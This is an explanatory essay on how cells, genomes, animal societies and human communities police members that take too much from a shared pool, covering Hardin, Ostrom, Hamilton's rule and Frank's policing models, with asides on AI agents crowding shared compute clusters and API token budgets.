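# How cooperative groups stop members from taking too much, and what carries over to AI agents sharing compute

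## What is resource-hogging, and why does it threaten cooperative groups?

Resource-hogging means taking more from a shared supply than the group could sustain if every member did the same. *Strategies of microbial cheater control* introduces cheating among microbes by comparing it to tumour cells, which draw nutrients and protection from the body as normal cells do but multiply without restriction. Cape honeybee workers can stop helping the colony and lay their own eggs, and *The tragedy of the commons in evolutionary biology* (Rankin, Bargum and Kokko) describes how the colony then collapses for lack of workers. A herder on a shared pasture can keep adding animals until the grass runs out. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) found from the logs of a Harvard computing cluster that in July 2026, people running AI agents (AI models that use tools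 to pursue a task over many steps) were 19.5% of the users and submitted 55.8% of the jobs.

### The arithmetic of a shared pool

Suppose ten users share a pasture or a compute cluster, and each could take one unit more than its agreed share. The extra unit is worth 1 to the user who takes it, but taking it thins the grass or slows the queue, which harms all ten users, including the taker, by 0.2 each. The taker gains 0.8 overall and the other nine lose 1.8 between them, so the group loses 1.

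| Other users who take an extra unit | Result for a user who holds back | Result for a user who takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 4 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 9 | −1.8 | −1.0 |

In every row, a member does 0.8 better by taking than by holding back. But if all ten take, each ends at −1.0, compared with zero if everyone had held back.

This is the tragedy of the commons, which the biologist Garrett Hardin illustrated with a story about herders in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He put the value of one more animal to its owner at nearly +1 and the owner's share of the overgrazing at "only a fraction of -1". On those figures the group roughly breaks even, so a tragedy also requires the total damage to exceed the gain. In general, if someone gains *b* by taking more and does damage *d*, split evenly among *n* users, the taker benefits whenever *b* is greater than *d*/*n*, and the group loses whenever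 *d* is greater than *b*. Both are true when *d* is between *b* and *n* times *b*. With ten users, that means damage between 1 and 10 times the gain, and with a thousand users, between 1 and 1,000 times, which is one reason to expect more trouble in large groups.

Real pools are seldom this simple, partly because taking more can bring diminishing returns. An animal cannot forage over all of a huge territory, and Rankin and colleagues list such diminishing returns among the things that can prevent a tragedy of the commons. In the example, a user whose next unit is worth less than 0.2 will not take it, even if nobody is watching.

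Hardin saw only two ways out, government control and private ownership. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, object that he described his pasture as "open to all", as if every jointly owned pasture were. Under open access nobody has the right to keep anyone out, whereas under common property a defined group holds the resource and can exclude outsiders. The standard model also assumes that users act independently, never talk to one another and don't try to change the rules. Hess and Ostrom accept its predictions where those assumptions hold, citing the collapse of the California sardine fishery. They deny that it applies to all shared resources, because many communities have organised themselves and avoided the trap. Elinor Ostrom drew a set of design principles from the ones that lasted.

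### Taking too much and giving too little

A pasture is a common-pool resource, which means that one person's use leaves less for others and it is hard to keep people out. Economists classify goods by these two properties. A doughnut is a private good, since eating it leaves less for others and it is easy to guard. Nobody can fence off a sunset, and watching it takes nothing from other viewers, so it is a public good. Irrigation systems and fisheries are the usual examples of common-pool resources.

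Members can therefore damage a group in two ways. They can over-use a resource that already exists, as the herder does, or they can fail to contribute to something that exists only because members make it. The second happens in the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. Its cells cooperate to build fruiting structures that release spores, but some strains contribute nothing to the non-spore parts and make more spores instead. Rankin and colleagues report that these strains can invade a population and drive it extinct. They treat both problems as tragedies of the commons, because in both the individual gains while the group's output falls. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because a cap on withdrawals stops over-use but doesn't make idle members contribute.

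Enforcing a cap is itself a contribution of this kind, because everyone benefits when somebody watches the pasture, including those who never take a turn. Benefiting from policing while leaving the work to others is called second-order free riding, and models of policing, such as the biologist Steven Frank's, have to overcome this problem.

Rankin and colleagues call a tragedy of the commons "collapsing" when selfishness destroys the whole resource and "component" when the resource shrinks but survives. In *Melipona* bees, more larvae become queens than is best for the colony, but not all of them do, and the colony survives but does less well. Component tragedies are probably very common. Collapses are hard to study because they tend to destroy the group, so the groups biologists can observe are disproportionately the ones whose defences worked.

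### Cheaters without motives

A cheater gains by taking more of a shared resource, or giving less, than the group's cooperation requires. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, offer a test for selfish behaviour that doesn't require guessing what the member wants. A behaviour is selfish if, without enforcement, a small increase in its strength raises the member's own reproductive success and lowers that of the others.

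Enforcement is any mechanism that works to reduce selfish behaviour within a cooperative group. Ågren and colleagues model the selfishness a member experiences by multiplying each partner's selfishness by how much the member deals with that partner, then adding up the results. Enforcement can lower this total by reducing dealings with selfish partners, as when the bobtail squid, which houses glowing bacteria in a light organ, shuts out strains that put resources into growth and make no light. It can also make existing partners behave less selfishly, as when workers of the ant *Dinoponera quadriceps* physically restrain a nestmate that challenges the breeding female.

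Policing is the part of enforcement in which some members act against the selfish behaviour of others, as those ants do. Self-enforcement happens within the member itself, as when a cell with damaged DNA kills itself. A sanction is a penalty that a member suffers after breaking a rule. Ågren and colleagues count an action as enforcement only if it evolved at least partly to reduce selfishness. A system administrator's rule did not evolve, so the sensible test is whether it reduces hogging.

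None of these words implies intent. A cheating cell has no motives; it carries a mutation that makes it divide, so its descendants become common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* (2003) explains that biologists also define altruism without reference to intent, by costs and benefits measured in expected offspring. A herder, by contrast, can foresee the ruined pasture and add the cow anyway. A cell, a herder and a software agent can still share a structure of incentives, meaning who gains from an extra unit, who bears the damage and who is in a position to notice. A mechanism that works on that structure may carry over from one to another, though one that depends on cells being unable to plan may not.

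### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

Some members hold back without enforcement, and the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained when natural selection should favour this. His rule, in the notation of Frank (2013), is *rB* − *C* > 0, where *C* is what the actor loses by the behaviour, *B* is what others gain from it, and *r* is the relatedness between them. A gene for helping can spread even if its bearer has fewer offspring as a result, provided the help goes to others who are likely to carry the same gene. Hamilton (1964) calculated that a full sibling carries a copy of a given gene with probability one half, and a half-sibling with probability one quarter.

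Relatedness measures how closely two organisms resemble each other compared with two picked at random from the surrounding population, as Jonathan Birch explains in *Philosopher Jonathan Birch on altruism in amoebas, Hamilton’s rule*. Clones score 1, and strangers score 0 even though members of one species have most of their genes in common.

The rule applies directly to the pool of ten if the payoffs are offspring. A user who holds back loses 0.8 and saves the other nine a total of 1.8, so restraint spreads when *r* × 1.8 is greater than 0.8, or when *r* is above about 0.44. Ten full siblings (*r* = 0.5) would just meet this condition. Ten half-siblings (*r* = 0.25) would fall well short, and ten strangers have no reason of this kind to hold back. The calculation assumes that the siblings share a pool but compete with the whole population for places in the next generation. If they compete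 mainly among themselves, each offspring that restraint saves displaces a relative's offspring, and much of the advantage disappears.

### Why selection pulls in two directions

Some vervet monkeys give an alarm call when they see a predator. A monkey that keeps quiet draws less attention and still hears the others' warnings, so it should do better than the callers in its group, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But a group of callers should lose fewer members than a group of silent monkeys.

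The pool of ten illustrates this conflict. Suppose one group has a single taker and nine restrained members, another has nine takers and one restrained member, and everyone starts from a baseline of 5 offspring. In the first group, the taker has 5.8 offspring and each restrained member has 4.8. In the second, each taker has 4.2 and the restrained member has 3.2. Takers have one more offspring than restrained members in both groups, but the first group produces 49 offspring in total and the second only 41. Across the two groups, restrained members average 4.64 offspring and takers 4.36, so restraint becomes more common overall.

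Restraint gains because most restrained members live among others like themselves. On average, 80% of a restrained member's companions are restrained, compared with 20% of a taker's. The difference, 0.6, is the relatedness for this trait, and it exceeds the 0.44 that Hamilton's rule requires. If the groups had five takers each, restraint would lose by every measure. In this sense, selection among groups and selection among relatives are two ways of doing the same calculation, and Rankin and colleagues note that the mathematics allows either interpretation.

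However, the sorting has to be repeated, because if the two groups stay isolated, takers increase in both each generation until restraint is gone. Biologists once explained much of behaviour as being for the good of the species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, G. C. Williams and John Maynard Smith argued in the 1960s that selection among groups is inherently weak, and mathematical models seemed to show that it mattered only under narrow conditions. The bacteria that multiply until they go extinct illustrate this, because selection among cells favours rapid multiplication even when it destroys the population.

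Enforcement can get around this problem even when group members are unrelated. The damage from taking too much falls equally on every member, so a taker leads its companions by the full 1 unit it gained. If some mechanism removes that lead, selection within the group stops favouring takers, whoever the other members are. This is why Ågren and colleagues find enforcement in alliances where kinship cannot help, such as those between a host and its microbes.

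### Compute as a commons

Compute means processor time, memory, bandwidth and calls to AI models. In 2003, Hess and Ostrom listed mainframe computers among common-pool resources, with central processing units as what users withdraw. Passwords can keep strangers out of a cluster, but it is harder to restrict people who already have access. AI agents make this harder still because they work through their owners' accounts and use the same command line. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues doubt that a facility could enforce a ban on them.

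In their Harvard data, agents put more pressure on the scheduler (the program that decides who gets which share of the machine, and when) than on the processors. Per head, users with agents submitted about five times as many jobs as other users but used only about 1.7 times as much processor time. Many of the agents' jobs were very short, and a third ended within a minute. Agents also checked on their jobs more often, sending the scheduler 3.18 queries per job, against 1.87 for humans. A large share doesn't prove cheating, since people who adopt agents may have more work to do. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, set up a clearer conflict, in which one agent's six jobs fill a two-processor queue and the agent gives up about 22% of them on average when a second agent needs room.

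The capacity available under an API limit, the cap on how much a customer may ask of a hosted model, can be overused like a shared pasture. *Worse Together* (2026) describes a cluster where all jobs share a budget of 100 million output tokens, the word fragments that a model writes, and a limit of 400,000 tokens a minute. Each worker uses about 2,000 tokens a minute and a job may have up to 100 workers, so two full-size jobs reach the limit. Beyond that, the scheduler interrupts work in progress and discards the partial output. Regenerating it draws on the budget again, so crowding wastes tokens that all the jobs share.

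Unlike overgrazing a pasture, overloading an ordinary processor for an hour does not reduce the next hour's supply, and an idle hour cannot be saved for later. A hog mostly delays other users, but delays and refused requests can be harmful. A single coding agent may use 50,000 to 500,000 tokens over dozens of calls, each building on the last, and according to *HiveMind* (2026) it typically cannot recover when one call fails midway. A burst of requests from another user can therefore make it lose the whole session.

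### Limits in advance, or detection and punishment

The mechanisms that restrain cheaters fall into two types. Some set limits in advance so that members cannot take extra. Honeybees raise new queens only in special cells that the workers control, and a larva elsewhere in the comb cannot become a queen by eating more. A computer quota limits memory use in the same way. Other mechanisms let members act, then detect cheating and penalize it. For example, honeybee workers regularly eat eggs that other workers have laid. Some mechanisms combine features of both types. A cell has the machinery to kill itself from the start, but that machinery acts only once it has detected damage.

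A limit requires someone to know beforehand roughly how much each member should have, and it binds honest members along with cheaters. If it is too tight, part of the pool goes to waste. Punishment leaves members free until they break a rule, but it depends on catching them. In the pool of ten, if every offence is punished, a penalty just above 0.8 makes taking unprofitable. If enforcers catch only one offence in four, the penalty has to exceed 3.2, and if a cheater halves its chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed 6.4.

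## When does it pay members to police one another?

Policing takes time and energy and can end in a fight, so members have a reason to leave it to others. In 1995 Steven Frank published a short model of when natural selection would favour policing anyway. In this model, policing can spread when *r*, the relatedness within a group, is below 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of policing. The model therefore implies that policing should start more easily among strangers than among close relatives, a result Frank called surprising. Much of the later theory extends his model or disputes its assumptions.

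### Competition without policing

Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, begins with a group that has no police. Each member has a level of competitiveness *z*, the effort it puts into grabbing a larger share of the group's resources, and the group average is *z̄*. A member's fitness, or reproductive success, is

*w* = (*z*/*z̄*)(1 − *z̄*)

The term (1 − *z̄*) is the group's output, which shrinks as members compete harder, much as a pasture yields less when herders overgraze it. The term *z*/*z̄* is the member's share of that output. A member that competes twice as hard as the average gets twice the average share.

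Suppose a mutation raises its bearers' competitiveness by a small amount *e*. Because relatives tend to carry the same mutation, the group's average rises by *re*. The bearer's share then grows by a fraction (1 − *r*)*e*/*z*, and the group's output shrinks by a fraction *re*/(1 − *z*). These effects cancel when *z* = 1 − *r*. Selection favors more competitiveness below that level and less above it, so competitiveness settles at *z\** = 1 − *r*. Everyone then has the same share, so fitness equals the remaining output, which is *r*.

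Relatedness means something slightly different here than in Hamilton's rule, because each member counts as part of its own group. In a group of *N* strangers, *r* is therefore 1/*N*, not 0. For ten strangers, *r* is 0.1, competitiveness settles at 0.9 and each member has a fitness of 0.1, compared with 1 if nobody competed.

### Adding the police

Frank then gives each member a second trait, *a*, the effort it puts into policing, with a group average of *ā*. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, writes fitness as

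*w* = (1 − *ca* − *dz*)[*ā* + (1 − *ā*)*z*/*z̄*][1 − (1 − *ā*)*z̄*]

The term 1 − *ca* − *dz* is the vigour a member has left after its own policing, which reduces vigour at a rate *c*, and its own competing, which reduces it at a rate *d*. The middle bracket is the member's share of the resources. Policing divides a fraction *ā* of the group's resources equally, and members compete for the rest as before. The last bracket is the group's output, which is now reduced only by the competition that policing does not prevent.

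If competing doesn't directly reduce a member's fitness (*d* = 0), *c* is 0.3 and all ten strangers police fully, each has a fitness of 0.7 × 1 × 1 = 0.7, seven times what they had without policing. But a large benefit to the group doesn't explain how policing starts, because the first member to police acts alone.

If one of the ten begins to police with an effort of 0.1, it loses 3% of its vigour. The group's average policing rises to 0.01, which lifts the group's output from 0.1 to 0.109. The policing member ends up with 0.97 × 0.109, or about 0.106. Members of groups without policing still get 0.1, so policing spreads. In general, a small policing effort *a* reduces the member's vigour by a fraction *ca* and raises its group's output by a fraction (1 − *r*)*a*. Policing spreads if the gain exceeds the loss, which happens when *c* is below 1 − *r*.

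| Ten members who are | *r*, counting oneself | Competitiveness without policing | Fitness without policing | Policing can start if *c* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Half-siblings | 0.325 | 0.675 | 0.325 | 0.675 |
| Full siblings | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Clones | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Low relatedness favours policing because unrelated members gain a lot from it. Among the ten strangers, suppressing 1% of the competition raises output by 9%. Clones already hold back, so policing would use up some of their resources without any benefit.

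### Free riding on the police

In a group of ten strangers where only one polices, the other nine each have a fitness of 0.109, slightly more than the 0.106 of the member that polices. This is second-order free riding, and it happens in every group where some members police and others don't.

Policing still spreads in Frank's model because a trait's spread depends on its carriers' fitness relative to the whole population, and most of the population lives in groups with no police. The argument therefore requires many groups. If the ten strangers were the entire population, the one that policed would be the least fit and its trait would disappear.

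### Policing and evasion

When members lose nothing by competing, more policing makes them compete harder, because any competition that gets past the police still wins them a larger share. Frank suggests viewing part of this effort as an attempt to avoid the police.

The effect can be large. If the ten strangers police half of their resources, competitiveness rises from 0.9 to about 1.64 under the model's equation. The amount that escapes policing is then 0.82, compared with 0.45 if members had kept competing at 0.9. With *c* at 0.3, each member's fitness is only about 0.15 under half-policing, against 0.7 under full policing. As policing approaches completeness, competitiveness approaches 9.

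A group in this state has come to depend on its police. If it suddenly lost them, it would do worse than a group that had never had any, because its members' competitiveness, being above 1, would push its output below zero. Frank compares such members to a deep-sea fish, whose internal pressure makes it burst at the surface.

The spiral slows when competing harms the member who does it (*d* above zero), because the harm comes from all of a member's competitive effort, including the part that policing blocks. Competitiveness then often rises under moderate policing and falls again under heavy policing, and policing tends to level off before it is complete. A higher *d* also leaves the group with less policing, since there is less competition to suppress.

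### What policing costs

In Frank's model, a member that polices others gives up a fraction of whatever it would otherwise have had. In a group of ten strangers, it would have had very little, so it gives up very little. El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, point out that a member therefore gives up little by policing where selfishness is worst. When the researchers removed Frank's assumption, selection favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness.

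In a simplified calculation, suppose a policing effort *a* lowers a member's fitness by a fixed amount *ca*, however poor the group is. It also raises output by *r*(1 − *r*)*a*, so policing can start only if *c* is below *r*(1 − *r*). That limit is 0.09 for ten strangers, 0.22 for half-siblings, 0.25 for full siblings and 0 for clones. If *c* is 0.2, both groups of siblings will start policing. The strangers won't, even though full policing would raise their fitness from 0.1 to 0.8, because one stranger's effort raises its group's output too little to make up for the fitness it loses.

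El Mouden and colleagues also questioned the assumption that policing restores everything selfishness destroys. A worker bee that eats a nestmate's egg, for example, doesn't give the colony back all the energy that went into laying it. When they allowed for such losses, policing never became complete. Large groups and strong competition among relatives made policing less likely to evolve.

They also found that policing is easier to maintain than to start. Evasion produces this pattern in the fixed-cost calculation. Once all ten strangers police fully, they also compete so hard that any lapse in policing does a lot of harm. Selection then maintains full policing at any cost below 0.9, whereas policing could start only at a cost below 0.09. If that is roughly right, the presence of policing in a group today is little evidence of whether it could arise there from nothing.

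Ågren and colleagues made a different change to what policers give up, and their result was more favourable to policing. They modelled self-copying molecules in an early cell, where a molecule that blocks its neighbours' extra copying has less time for its own extra copying, so policing reduces the policer's selfish gains. Policing spreads whenever the model's cost parameter is below 1, at any level of relatedness, and eventually eliminates the conflict completely. However, policing never evolves unless blocking improves the output of the whole cell.

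The three versions give different results for unrelated members because they differ in how policing burdens the members who do it. How closely members are related is therefore not enough to predict whether they will police one another.

### Punishment that pays off later

In the cases so far, policing brings an immediate benefit because stopping a grab leaves more for everyone. Punishment often brings no benefit at first. *Punishment: one tool, many uses* (2019), a review, gives the classic definition by the biologists Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoffrey Parker. A punisher accepts a temporary loss to leave a cheater worse off, and recovers the loss later because the cheater cooperates more with the punisher.

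Frank's 2003 model of ostracism doesn't require cheaters to reform. It has two periods. In the first, members act either selfishly or cooperatively, and cooperating costs a fraction *d* of fitness (*d* is no longer the cost of competing). Cooperators can also pay to expel selfish members, at a cost that grows with the number of selfish members to deal with. In the second period the remaining members repeat their earlier behaviour, and everyone benefits from a group with fewer selfish members. *K* is the weight of the second period relative to the first. Ostracism can spread from zero when

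*c* < *K*(*d* − *r*)/(1 − *d*)

In a group of ten strangers, as before, with a cooperation cost of 0.3, about 70% of behaviour is selfish without ostracism. If the second period matters as much as the first (*K* = 1), ostracism spreads only if *c* is below about 0.29. If it matters twice as much, the limit rises to about 0.57. Ostracism can therefore spread at a higher cost when members will stay together for a long time. When *d* is below *r*, the right-hand side is negative and ostracism never spreads, because the cost of cooperation is low enough that members provide most of it without being policed.

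Second-order free riding is a more serious problem here. A cooperator that expels nobody avoids the burden of doing so and still benefits later from the improved group. Frank claims only that competition between groups partly offsets this. Among strangers, a member receives 1/*n* of the improvement it brings to a group of *n*, so the incentive to police weakens as groups grow.

### Waiting for others to join in

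A member who punishes alone loses the most by it and can achieve the least. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) argues that this difficulty arose in earlier models because the punishers in them acted alone and automatically. Anthropologists, by contrast, describe people who gossip first and punish only once most of the group agrees that punishment is justified.

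Their model has groups of 18 that interact 25 times on average. At the start, members who are willing to punish send a costly signal, and they punish only if enough others have signalled too. The cost to each punisher falls with the square of the number taking part. A lone punisher bears 1.5 times the cost of cooperating. When four punish together, each bears about 0.09 times the cost of cooperating, for a total of 0.38 times.

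Even so, rare punishers could not spread when groups formed at random. A rare punisher usually had no partners, so signaling left it worse off. Boyd and colleagues then set relatedness at 0.07, their rough estimate for human foraging groups (on a scale where strangers score 0). Rare punishers now spread if cooperation gave the group four times what the cooperator gave up, as long as each punisher needed at most three others to join it. They still failed if cooperation gave the group only twice what the cooperator gave up. Four punishers in a group of 18 were enough to secure about two-thirds of the possible gains from cooperation.

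In this model, second-order free riders who cooperate when they see enough signals but never punish do well. As they spread, they replace the members who would not have cooperated at the outset, and the number of punishers hardly changes. Punishers persist because some groups contain exactly the minimum number needed. If a punisher in one of those groups stopped punishing, it would lose the benefits of cooperation along with everyone else. Members who signal and then fail to punish are a greater danger. To keep them out, signaling has to be burdensome enough that bluffing brings no net benefit.

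### Why the strong do the policing

Frank's 1996 article also covers groups whose members differ in strength or resources. A given policing effort takes a smaller fraction of a strong member's resources, and small differences in strength produce large differences in policing. A member with α more than the average polices α/*c* more than the average.

In one of Frank's examples, *c* is 0.1, half the members have 7.5% more resources than average, and half have 7.5% less. The stronger members police at twice the average rate, and the weaker ones don't police at all. Both end up with 0.925 times the original average, because the stronger members spend everything they have beyond what the weaker ones have on policing. Frank derived this result for modest differences in resources. He expected a similar pattern for larger differences but had no proof.

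Observations of animals fit the prediction. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* (2022) notes that animals that punish are mostly the dominant members of their groups. The review explains that dominant members benefit most when others cooperate, because they control the food and do most of the breeding. They may also have less to fear from retaliation. However, Frank's equation divides policed resources equally, so it can't represent the risk that a dominant member restrains everyone else and takes more for itself.

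### A test on Swiss cantons

Kümmerli (2011), in *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, looked for the predicted pattern in Switzerland, whose 26 cantons run their own police forces under one federal criminal code. He measured cheating by crimes per head and policing by police spending per head. He replaced relatedness with an index of similarity, which was highest in cantons with few inhabitants and a small share of foreigners.

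According to his figures, the city canton of Basel-Stadt spent about 770 francs per head on police and registered 109 crimes per thousand inhabitants, while rural Appenzell Innerrhoden spent about 240 francs and registered 27. Consistent with the theory, across all the cantons in 2009, those whose residents were more alike had less crime, after allowing for police spending (a correlation of −0.81), and spent less on police (−0.54).

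The theory also predicts that policing reduces crime, but cantons with more policing had more crime (+0.70). Kümmerli attributes this to high-crime cantons spending more on police, so he looked at how spending and crime changed between 2005 and 2007. In the 16 cantons that increased police spending, crime fell by an average of 3.6 per thousand people. In the six that cut it, crime rose by 1.8 per thousand, though that figure is very uncertain because there were so few cantons.

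Kümmerli's claim of full support for the theory seems too strong. His index separates small rural cantons from large urban ones, and cities might have more crime and more police for reasons unrelated to kinship. Cities also draw commuters and visitors, who can raise the number of crimes but aren't counted in the population. Kümmerli warns that correlations can't establish causes and recommends laboratory experiments that manipulate similarity directly.

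### How common is enforcement?

These models show when policing could evolve, but not how often it did. Ågren and colleagues argue that enforcement is central to cooperation at every level of life, from the genes in a genome to partnerships between species. They call its two forms partner choice and partner manipulation. A bumblebee exercises partner choice when it abandons a plant that offers too little nectar. Male superb fairy-wrens use partner manipulation when they punish helpers that experimenters have prevented from helping. Partner choice can protect a member even from partners whose behaviour never changes, but only if the member can find another partner or go without one.

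Their case rests partly on six models of early replicating molecules, the bacteria that lived inside early cells, cancer, animal groups, hosts with microbes, and plants with pollinators. In each model, selfishness spreads when enforcement is impossible. When enforcement is possible, it evolves under a wide range of conditions, although it can fail to evolve if it greatly reduces the enforcer's own survival or reproduction. Comparisons between fig species provide further evidence. Fig trees can drop fruit containing the young of wasps that failed to pollinate them, and more of the wasps carry pollen in the fig species that do this most readily.

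Ågren and colleagues acknowledge that the survey is biased, because it can include only systems in which someone has looked for enforcement. They also accept that enforcement is not the most important mechanism in every case of cooperation.

*Cheating and punishment in cooperative animal societies* (Christina Riehl and Megan Frederickson, 2016) argues that cheating and punishment are both probably rarer than biologists suppose. Uncooperative animals typically have lower fitness than cooperative ones even when nobody punishes them, so there may be little cheating for punishment to prevent. Behaviour that looks like punishment might also have evolved before the cooperation it seems to protect.

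Later experiments gave mixed results. *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice* (2017) reports that females did not punish "lazy" nursing partners. In *Commodity-specific punishment for experimentally induced defection in cooperatively breeding fish*, Naef and Taborsky (2020) stopped subordinate fish from helping with two tasks and found that the response depended on which task was left undone.

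Punishment can also be rare because the threat of it works. *The role of threats in animal cooperation* (Cant, 2010) describes experimental evidence that hidden threats limit selfishness in some animals, although threats seem to have no effect in others. A group that obeys a credible threat looks much like a group with no temptation to cheat, but researchers can tell them apart by making a member break the rules. When researchers arranged for subordinate banded mongooses to breed without the dominant ones, other mongooses killed the offspring, whereas house mice did nothing in response to a similar provocation.

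The two sides also consider different ranges of cases. Riehl and Frederickson examined cheating and punishment in animal societies, while enforcement in the broad sense includes silencing a gene, walling off a larva and leaving a bad partner. Their objection is a good reason to doubt that punishment sustains cooperation in most animal societies. It is much weaker against the evidence from genomes, cells and partnerships between species, where kinship often can't explain cooperation and biologists have identified many of the mechanisms that suppress selfishness.

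## How do genomes and bodies stop genes and cells from taking more than their share?

Animals have two copies of most chromosomes, but an egg or sperm carries only one of each. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives each copy an equal chance of being included. Neither copy can improve its odds, so a gene can become more common only by helping the whole animal have more offspring. Fair meiosis corresponds to complete policing in Frank's model, because shares are equal however hard the members compete.

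### Genes that beat the lottery

A gene that gets into more than half of its carrier's working eggs or sperm can spread even if it harms the animal. Such genes are called meiotic drivers, and some work by killing the eggs or sperm that lack them. Suppose a driver reaches 95% of its carrier's offspring instead of the usual 50%. While it is rare, it can spread even if its carriers have 47% fewer offspring than other animals, since 0.95 × 0.53 is slightly more than 0.5.

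Some drivers limit themselves. As Ågren and colleagues point out, a driver that kills its rivals has nothing left to kill once every chromosome in the population carries it. Other drivers are blocked by suppressors, which are genes elsewhere in the genome. A gene on another chromosome reaches half of the offspring with or without the driver, but it loses copies if the driver leaves the animal with fewer offspring, so mutations that stop a harmful driver tend to spread. Suppression is a concern for researchers building artificial drivers, for example to make mosquitoes carry less malaria. Ågren and colleagues expect such drivers to last longest where they hardly harm the host.

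Transposable elements raise their chances of being inherited by copying themselves into new places in the genome. They make up about half of human DNA. Many species silence them with small RNA molecules that match an element's sequence and direct proteins to destroy its RNA or stop its DNA from being transcribed. An element can escape silencing if its sequence changes, or if it enters a species that has no matching small RNAs.

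The P element did the latter. Biologists first detected it in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* in the 1970s, because crosses with females that lacked it produced defective offspring. American populations of the fly evolved the ability to silence it in less than 40 years. The element has since entered a related species, *D. simulans*, where it causes deformities and sterility, but several strains already seem able to silence it. The alpine plant *Arabis alpina* seems to have lost effective control of one class of elements, and the DNA derived from them is now larger than the entire genome of related species.

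Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, have genes of their own. If both parents passed them on, the two sets would compete inside the offspring, and the faster copiers would win even if they supplied less energy. In most species, only one parent passes them on, which prevents this competition. Ågren and colleagues' model suggests that this arrangement evolved at least partly as enforcement. But inheritance through one parent creates a new conflict, because mitochondria that pass only through mothers gain nothing from sons or pollen. Several plant species carry mitochondrial genes that cause male sterility, along with nuclear genes that suppress this effect and restore fertility. The suppression can hide the conflict. Male sterility is rare in wild populations of one monkey flower, but it appears when researchers cross the plant with a close relative that lacks the right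 suppressors.

### Starting each body from one cell

The cells of an animal descend from a single fertilised egg, so they begin as clones with a relatedness of 1. Mutations later produce cheaters, which are cells that multiply by exploiting the others. If an egg carries such a mutation, every cell in the next body inherits it. The mutants then have no cooperative cells to exploit, and the body has to survive with all its cells behaving that way. Starting from a single cell therefore separates cheaters from the cells they exploit in each generation, without having to detect them. A cheater can avoid this only by mixing with cells from another body.

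The amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* allows such mixing. Its cells live separately until food runs out, then gather into a fruiting body in which about 80% become spores and the rest die to form a stalk. In 2011 Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues evolved lines of the amoeba under low relatedness, so that new mutants kept meeting cells they could exploit. This produced cheaters that could no longer build fruiting bodies on their own. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* links that loss to a receptor that evolved in parallel in separate lines.

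In *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) evolved two variants of the mould *Neurospora crassa*, only one of which could fuse with other individuals. Cooperation stayed high in the variant that couldn't fuse but fell in every replicate line of the variant that could, where spore yield dropped threefold on average. The cheaters responsible invested less in the non-reproductive parts of the fungus and did better than non-cheaters when the two fused.

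Low relatedness doesn't always favour cheaters. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) mixed eight wild strains of *Dictyostelium* and followed them for ten social generations. One strain took over all twelve high-relatedness populations, while three strains predominated in all twelve low-relatedness ones. Cheating didn't account for the difference. Relatedness within fruiting bodies is usually high in the wild, and ten generations left little time for new cheaters to arise.

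Many animals also set aside a germ line, the cells that will produce eggs and sperm, early in development. A later mutation in a skin or liver cell therefore can't pass to the animal's offspring. The mutant cell can still multiply until the animal dies, but then its lineage normally ends. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* (Capp, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) observes that cancers have to evolve their abilities afresh in each host, unless they can infect another. The body's defences, by contrast, pass from parent to offspring and can improve over millions of years.

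### Checks inside the cell

*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes five foundations of multicellular cooperation. Cells limit their own division, die when the body no longer needs them, specialise in different tasks, share resources, and maintain the material around them. In cancer, cells divide without restraint, survive when they should die, fail to specialise, monopolise resources and damage their surroundings. Controls inside the cell protect the first three foundations.

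Most cells divide only after they receive growth signals from other cells. Until the signals arrive, a protein made by the gene *RB1* stops the cell from copying its DNA. Many cells also die without survival signals, much as some software permissions expire unless renewed. A cell can escape these controls if a mutation leaves a growth receptor permanently switched on or disables *RB1*. It can also get its signals from other cancer cells. In a breast cancer experiment that Capp and colleagues describe, the tumour grew to full size only when it contained two types of cell, because one depended on a growth signal that the other released.

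DNA damage activates p53, a protein encoded by the gene *TP53*. Depending on the damage, p53 can pause division while the cell repairs itself, stop division permanently or trigger apoptosis, in which the cell dismantles itself. A cell escapes this check on itself by losing both copies of *TP53* or by disabling something p53 depends on. In cancerous mollusc blood cells, for example, another protein traps p53 outside the nucleus, where it can't switch on genes.

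Specialisation limits the damage that mutant cells can do. In skin, gut and blood, a small number of stem cells keep dividing, while their descendants specialise and eventually disappear. Human skin cells may turn over in 40 to 56 days, so a mutation in a cell that has already specialised usually disappears with it. Mutations in stem cells are more dangerous because those cells remain. However, many mutations that promote tumours in the blood stem cells of mammals also make those cells more likely to turn into types that cannot divide, and healthy stem cells then replace them. To escape this control, a mutant cell has to keep dividing without specialising. Aktipis and colleagues found such failures of specialisation in every form of multicellular life they surveyed, from animals to algae.

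### How many barriers does a large animal need?

A cell normally has to break through several of these barriers before it becomes cancerous. Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, gives the lifetime risk of a particular cancer as

*p* = *C*(*ukT*)<sup>*M*</sup>

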